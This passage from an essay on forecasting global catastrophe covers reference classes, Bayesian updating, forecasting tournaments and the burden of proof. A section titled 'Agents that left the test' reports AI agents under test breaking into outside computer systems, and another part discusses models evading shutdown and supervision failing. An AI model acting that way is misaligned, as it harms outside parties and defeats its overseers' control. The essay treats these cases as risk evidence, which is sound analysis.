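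Unlike most forecasts of AI catastrophe, these are measurements of something relevant, but they don't yet give a probability of losing control of the Earth. The physicists who calculated whether a bomb could ignite the air knew the laws that govern how hot gas gains and loses energy. To make a similar calculation for AI, a developer would have to know at least how a score in a game relates to supervision in real work, whether the trend continues for systems much more capable than any in the experiment, and whether an AI behaves the same way when it can tell that nobody is testing it. Companies would also have to agree on what losing control means for their figures to be comparable.

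Even a perfect measurement of how often supervision fails would leave the chance of losing control very uncertain. Suppose supervision fails 48 percent of the time, as in the debating game, and people lose control only if ten checks in a row fail. If the checks fail independently, the chance of that is 0.48¹⁰, or less than 0.1 percent, but if one blind spot makes all ten fail together, it is still 48 percent. Fouchier's critics made the same point about his safeguards, even though people knew a good deal about how cabinets and vaccines fail.

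Model error matters here too, but in the other direction. For the particle colliders, doubts about the calculation could only raise a tiny risk. A figure of 90 percent has more room to fall. If a reader gives the model behind it a 20 percent chance of being sound, and would otherwise have put the risk at 5 percent, her estimate should be

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22

That 22 percent is hardly reassuring, but most of it comes from her 20 percent trust in the model, which she had to guess.

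The proposal could be useful even before anyone can calculate the constant, because a company that tries will have to write down the steps it relies on, and outsiders can then test some of them. The danger is that a company publishes a low estimate based on assumptions nobody can check, and regulators treat it like a failure rate for an aircraft engine.

### Agents that left the test

In 2026 AI developers disclosed several incidents in which AI agents under test had entered outside computer systems without authorisation. An agent is an AI that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The developers had meant the tests to stay within fixed limits, and some of the tests had been set up incorrectly.

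These incidents are good evidence against forecasting from a project's plan alone. Someone who read only the plan for such a test would have concluded that it couldn't harm an outside organisation, because no stage involved one. Foreseeing the problem would have required asking what a capable agent could reach from where it was running and what might lead it there. CDC staff also trusted their plan when they moved live pathogens in 2014.

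None of the incidents was a global catastrophe, so they don't provide a base rate for one. They can't easily provide a base rate for break-ins either, because that would require the number of comparable tests in which the agents did not break in, and a record of the break-ins that nobody noticed or reported. Lipsitch and Inglesby had a denominator of 2,044 laboratory-years and models of how influenza spreads from one infected worker. Nobody has a comparable model of how an agent's break-in to someone else's computer could lead to the end of civilisation.

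Of the four conditions for a catastrophe, the incidents mostly bear on reach. They show that an AI can escape from where its developers meant to keep it. They also make it harder to argue that dangerous behaviour will appear only after companies have slowly deployed AI across the economy, which counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor. The incidents are mildly reassuring about the last condition, that everyone else fails to stop it, because people did find out and respond. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a superintelligence would prevent people from doing so.

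The sceptics in the institute's study said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, so they should now be somewhat more worried than they were in 2023. The break-ins alone don't amount to the finding that Blake and Yael considered, which requires evidence that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Even that finding wouldn't have alarmed everyone. James, a sceptic, thought it would probably lead people to work harder on safety, and a few concerned participants said they would be relieved that the tests had caught it.

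## How to combine the two views

In the study of AI risk, the sceptics and the concerned participants both used past cases and arguments about mechanisms, but they mostly combined them intuitively. Psychologists and statisticians have proposed more explicit rules. Each rule needs numbers that a forecaster can often get from records for an ordinary project but may have to guess for a global catastrophe.

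### Moving from the average towards the hunch

Kahneman and Tversky described a way to correct intuitive forecasts in their 1977 report, which they published as a paper in 1979. An expert chooses a reference class, finds its average outcome, and makes an intuitive forecast for the present case. She then moves away from the average only as far as such forecasts have proved accurate:

corrected forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive forecast − class average)

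Here ρ is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. It is 0 if the forecasts are useless, which leaves her estimate at the average, and 1 if they are perfect.

Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books sell 4,000. If he has no record of his past forecasts, he can estimate how often he would correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts. They suggest doubling that share and subtracting 1 to get a rough value for ρ. A publisher who would be right 80 percent of the time gets 0.6, and his corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

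Kahneman's textbook team expected to need about two years. The teams Fox remembered had taken seven to ten, so 8.5 years is a reasonable average for those that finished. With ρ at 0.2, the corrected forecast is

8.5 + 0.2 × (2 − 8.5) = 7.2 years

This estimate is close to the eight years the book took. With ρ at 0.6 the estimate would be 4.6 years, and the team had no record they could use to choose the value of ρ. The 40 percent chance of never finishing needs a separate forecast.

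The formula also assumes that intuitive forecasts are too extreme but not biased in one direction. If Fox's other teams had also expected to finish in two years, this team's guess of two years was no evidence that it would be faster than they were, and the right forecast was 8.5 years whatever the value of ρ. Fox's remark that the team was slightly below average was more useful, because it compared the team with the others. If slightly below average means nine years, a ρ of 0.2 gives a forecast of 8.6 years.

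Kahneman and Tversky said that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. They also considered the objection that it will almost never predict an outcome outside the range of past cases. They answered that a forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many ordinary ones exceptional, and that in most situations this isn't worth it. It may be worth it for global catastrophes, since missing one could be far worse than many false alarms. But nobody can calculate the correlation ρ for global catastrophes, because a correlation requires outcomes that differ and no project has caused a global catastrophe so far.

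### Treating the mechanism as evidence

Bayes' theorem can combine a base rate with an analysis of mechanisms even if no catastrophe has ever happened, as long as the forecaster is willing to estimate three numbers. Suppose she thinks that 1 percent of projects of a certain kind are dangerous, meaning that they would cause a catastrophe if they went ahead. Analysts who look for a path to disaster find a plausible one in 90 percent of dangerous projects, and in 10 percent of safe ones. If they find one in the new project, then

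P(dangerous | path found) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8.3%

If they find none,

P(dangerous | no path found) = (0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 0.11%

Finding a plausible path to catastrophe raises the estimated risk about eightfold, and finding none lowers it about ninefold. But even when good analysts find a plausible path, the project is safe 11 times out of 12, because safe projects are so much more common that most of these findings are false alarms.

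The weight given to the inside view should depend on how well it distinguishes dangerous projects from safe ones. The table shows the risk after the analysts find a path to catastrophe, and then the risk after they find none. The percentages in the headings show how often they find a path in dangerous projects and in safe ones.

| Base rate | Weak analysis (60%, 40%) | Good analysis (90%, 10%) | Excellent analysis (99%, 1%) |
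|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.015% or 0.007% | 0.09% or 0.001% | 1% or 0.0001% |
| 1% | 1.5% or 0.67% | 8.3% or 0.11% | 50% or 0.01% |
| 30% | 39% or 22% | 79% or 4.5% | 98% or 0.43% |

When the analysis is weak, the forecaster's estimate stays close to the base rate from the outside view, whatever the analysts report. Excellent analysis can change her estimate by a factor of 100, but the estimate will still be low if the base rate is very low. If only 1 in 10,000 projects is dangerous, even excellent analysts who find a path to catastrophe are wrong 99 times out of 100.

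An analysis can also be informative mainly in one direction. Imaginative analysts might find a path to disaster in 99 percent of dangerous projects and 90 percent of safe ones. If they find one, a forecaster's risk estimate of 1 percent should rise only to 1.1 percent, because they find one in nearly every project. If they search just as hard and find none, the estimate should fall to 0.1 percent. Cautious analysts, who report only paths they can demonstrate, might find one in 10 percent of dangerous projects and 0.1 percent of safe ones. A warning from them should raise the estimate from 1 percent to 50 percent, but if they find no path, it should fall only to 0.9 percent. Before reacting to a warning, a forecaster should ask how often the same analysts would warn about a safe project.

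The hard part is estimating how often analysts are wrong, because that requires a set of projects known to be dangerous or safe, and nobody has such a set for global catastrophes. Researchers could instead test analysts on smaller disasters. They could show them the original plans for chemical plants or drugs, some of which later killed people, without revealing the outcomes. The results might not carry over to a new kind of technology, but they would be better than a guess. A very low final estimate would still be hard to justify, because the model used to produce it could be wrong.

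Forecasters can also count the same fact twice. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that data about similar cases differ from a Bayesian prior, which is whatever someone believed before the latest evidence. The difference matters when the reference class already reflects part of the mechanism. If the 1 percent is the rate among technologies that can copy themselves, learning that the new technology can copy itself is no reason to raise the estimate, because every technology in the class can.

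### Averaging several models

A forecaster who can't settle on one reference class can use several. In *Model Combination and Adjustment*, a 2013 post, Luke Muehlhauser recommends weighting each class by its relevance, then cautiously adjusting the result using an inside view. His example is choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Online reviews, a friend's opinion and his own liking for Asian food each give him a forecast, and together they point to a Thai restaurant. Then someone gives him a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. None of his sources could have accounted for the fruit, so he has good reason to overrule them.

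The adjustment is sound because he knows what the molecule does, and the weights are reasonable because he has eaten in many restaurants and remembers which sources were right. Someone forecasting a global catastrophe has no such memories. Suppose three approaches put the risk from a new technology at 0.01, 1 and 20 percent. Their average is 7 percent, nearly all of it from the highest estimate. Their geometric mean, the cube root of the three multiplied together, is about 0.6 percent. Even with equal weights, the choice between these two reasonable ways of averaging changes the answer by a factor of 12.

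Statisticians have methods for learning the weights from data. A reader of Muehlhauser's post summarised a 2011 paper by Monteith and others on why Bayesian model averaging, which looks ideal in theory, often did worse in tests than cruder methods. The method allows for uncertainty about which model is correct but assumes that exactly one is, so as results come in, it shifts its weight to the best single model, even if a mixture would predict better. When Monteith and colleagues weighed whole mixtures against each other, their method beat the cruder ones. Without results that could favour one model, though, the weights stay where the forecaster put them.

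Averaging also makes it easy to count the same evidence more than once. If three teams of good analysts independently find a path to disaster, a risk estimate of 1 percent should rise to 88 percent. If all three took the path from the same paper, they have supplied only one piece of evidence, and the estimate should rise to 8.3 percent. Reference classes can also overlap, so someone who averages the records of "industrial inventions", "twentieth-century technologies" and "things people feared" may be counting nuclear power three times.

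In *Are Meta Views Outside Views?*, Hanson advises doing one's best with each view and combining the results in some simple way. He would give more weight to confident estimates and less to those that self-interest may have biased. The second adjustment is sensible, but confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people gave a range they were 98 percent sure of, the true value typically fell outside it more than a quarter of the time, and this overconfidence was worse when people knew less. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception. They make the same kind of forecast every day and soon learn whether they were right, which nobody can do with global catastrophes.

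In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo objects to the popular practice of using some outside-view methods, adding an inside view if one feels expert enough, and choosing the weights by intuition. He says he used to do this himself, but that it is neither Tetlock's advice nor the lesson of the forecasting tournaments. He thinks people now use the term "outside view" to cover for relying too much on intuition. Intuitive weights are less of a problem if the forecaster states them and shows how much the answer depends on them.

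Muehlhauser counted the end of rising chip speeds as a success for the inside view, but a researcher who looked into it for him found less clear evidence, which is a good argument for using both views. The industry's road maps did describe a "Red Brick Wall", a set of problems with no known solution, expected between about 2003 and 2005. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that the wall would stop progress. The road maps kept listing speeds that proved far too high until the 2007 edition, although they described these figures as targets. The engineers knew the mechanism but not whether someone would find a way around it, as people had many times before. A forecast that combined the two views would have given some weight to the wall and some to the long record of solutions to earlier problems.

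### What forecasting tournaments found

The best evidence that ordinary forecasters should start from comparison classes comes from tournaments that the American intelligence agencies' research arm has sponsored since 2010. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, gave a short training course to a randomly chosen group of its volunteers. The course taught them to look for comparison classes and base rates and to average several estimates, among other things. Chang and colleagues (2016) found that trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones in all four years, by 6 to 12 percent. Those who said they had used a comparison class also did better than those who didn't.

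The probability course covered so many topics that the experiment can't isolate the effect of teaching comparison classes. In the first year, another group learned to question assumptions, identify the main causes and imagine the best and worst cases, which is closer to an inside view. That training improved accuracy by 11 percent, compared with 10 percent for the probability course, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

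Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, call the evidence on comparison classes "far from decisive", because it relied on people reporting how they had reasoned by ticking a box. They trained a program to recognise comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations. For example, when asked whether North Korea would soon launch a medium-range missile, one forecaster speculated about what Kim Jong-un does when he feels ignored, while another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. The program would count only the second explanation as using a comparison class.

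In a 2019 tournament with 485 paid online workers, using comparison classes had a correlation of 0.18 with accuracy. In the Good Judgment Project's data the correlation was 0.32, the highest of anything measured there. These figures correspond to about 3 and 10 percent of the variation in accuracy. They don't establish that comparison classes improved accuracy, since better forecasters also wrote longer explanations, which have more room for a comparison. Acknowledging opposing arguments and trying to reconcile them had similar correlations with accuracy, 0.20 among the online workers and 0.28 in the Good Judgment Project's data. The best forecasters seem to have both looked up the record of similar cases and weighed opposing arguments about the case at hand.

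Telling a forecaster to use a base rate may not help much by itself. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four AI models from 2024 the same 100 questions with 38 different sets of instructions. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23. An instruction to start from the base rate improved the score by 0.011, which could easily be chance. An instruction to reason in Bayesian steps worsened it by 0.030, which is unlikely to be chance. The Bayesian instruction also produced forecasts further from 50 percent than the plain question did, so it may have made the models more confident without making them better informed. The study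 is weak evidence about newer models or people, but it is a warning that using Bayes' theorem can't make up for bad inputs.

All these tournaments asked about the near future. Questions stayed open for a few weeks to about a year, with an average of 97 days in the 2019 tournament. Forecasters could often find a usable record, such as past missile launches or gold prices. Errors about small risks also hardly affect the score, so a forecaster could win a tournament while being badly wrong about every small risk in it. Someone who says 0 percent when the true risk is 1 percent loses an average of only 0.0001 points, about a hundredth of the improvement that Schoenegger and colleagues couldn't distinguish from chance.

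Another objection is that yes-or-no forecasts leave out the size of the loss. According to *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), skill at such forecasts need not lead to good results when the stakes vary. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a pandemic that kills more than a million people. The expected toll is 20,000 if every such pandemic would kill two million, but about a million if one in ten would instead kill a billion. The correct yes-or-no forecast is 1 percent in both cases, so a forecaster can get it right without considering this difference.

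*The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to critics of this argument, adds that forecasting tournaments are incompatible with methods such as extreme value theory, which statisticians use to estimate the chance of events larger than any on record. The objection is strong for wars and pandemics, because their death tolls vary enormously. It matters less for human extinction, which either happens or doesn't, but tournaments are no better at measuring the chance of extinction.

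### How much proof to ask for

Kahneman and Tversky noted that a decision often depends more on what might happen at the extremes than on the best estimate. Suppose a project would probably produce a drug that saves 100,000 lives a year for 20 years, or two million in all, but might instead kill all eight billion people on Earth. If we count only lives, going ahead makes sense when

p × 8,000,000,000 < 2,000,000

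where p is the chance of catastrophe. So p has to be below 1 in 4,000. At 1 percent the project fails this test by a wide margin, even though it is 99 percent likely to be harmless.

A delay is worthwhile if what people learn during it could change the decision. Suppose good analysts, with the 90 and 10 percent rates used above, spend a year looking for a path to disaster and find none. The risk drops from 1 percent to about 1 in 900, which is still too high. If a second, independent team spends another year looking and also finds nothing, the risk drops to about 1 in 8,000, and the project can go ahead. The drug would have saved 200,000 lives in those two years, but the alternatives were to give it up or take a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. If the risk had been one in a billion from the start, the expected toll would have been eight lives, and even a one-day delay would have led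 to more deaths than that.

The second team helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. If both rely on the same assumptions, the risk may still be 1 in 900 after the second review. Two reviews also produce more false alarms than one, and the resulting deaths count against demanding proof of safety. If each review independently stops 10 percent of safe projects, together they stop 19 percent, which in this example means an average of 380,000 deaths for each safe project reviewed.

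Critics object that this kind of reasoning would let weak arguments block useful work. Anyone can imagine a way for a project to end the world, and multiplying even a tiny probability by eight billion gives an alarming number of expected deaths. Counting future generations makes that number far larger. When Kent counted them for particle colliders, his limit on acceptable risk fell by a factor of ten million. The same factor would reduce the 1 in 4,000 for the drug to 1 in 40 billion, and no review could show that a risk is that small.

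Bayes' theorem resolves part of this objection. A story that is as easy to tell about a safe project as about a dangerous one shouldn't change the estimate of risk. High stakes justify acting at a lower probability, but they don't make a bad argument better. A critic who wants to stop a project should therefore have to describe a path to catastrophe that most harmless projects lack, as physicists did when they asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

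Stopping a project can be dangerous too. Fouchier argued that his flu experiments might help prevent the next natural pandemic. A forecaster who counts future generations in the risks of research has to count them in the benefits as well, because including remote dangers on only one side biases the comparison.

Sometimes a specific warning survives criticism but nobody can say whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The drug should go ahead at the lower figure but not at the higher one. How much proof to demand then depends on how much harm a delay would do and whether people could lift it later. Holding off on mirror bacteria does little harm while nobody can make one, and governments could lift the restriction if the feared mechanism turned out not to work. A permanent ban on a drug that is ready to use would need much stronger evidence. Delays can turn into bans if every reassuring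 result leads to a demand for another study, so whoever imposes a delay should say beforehand which findings would end it.
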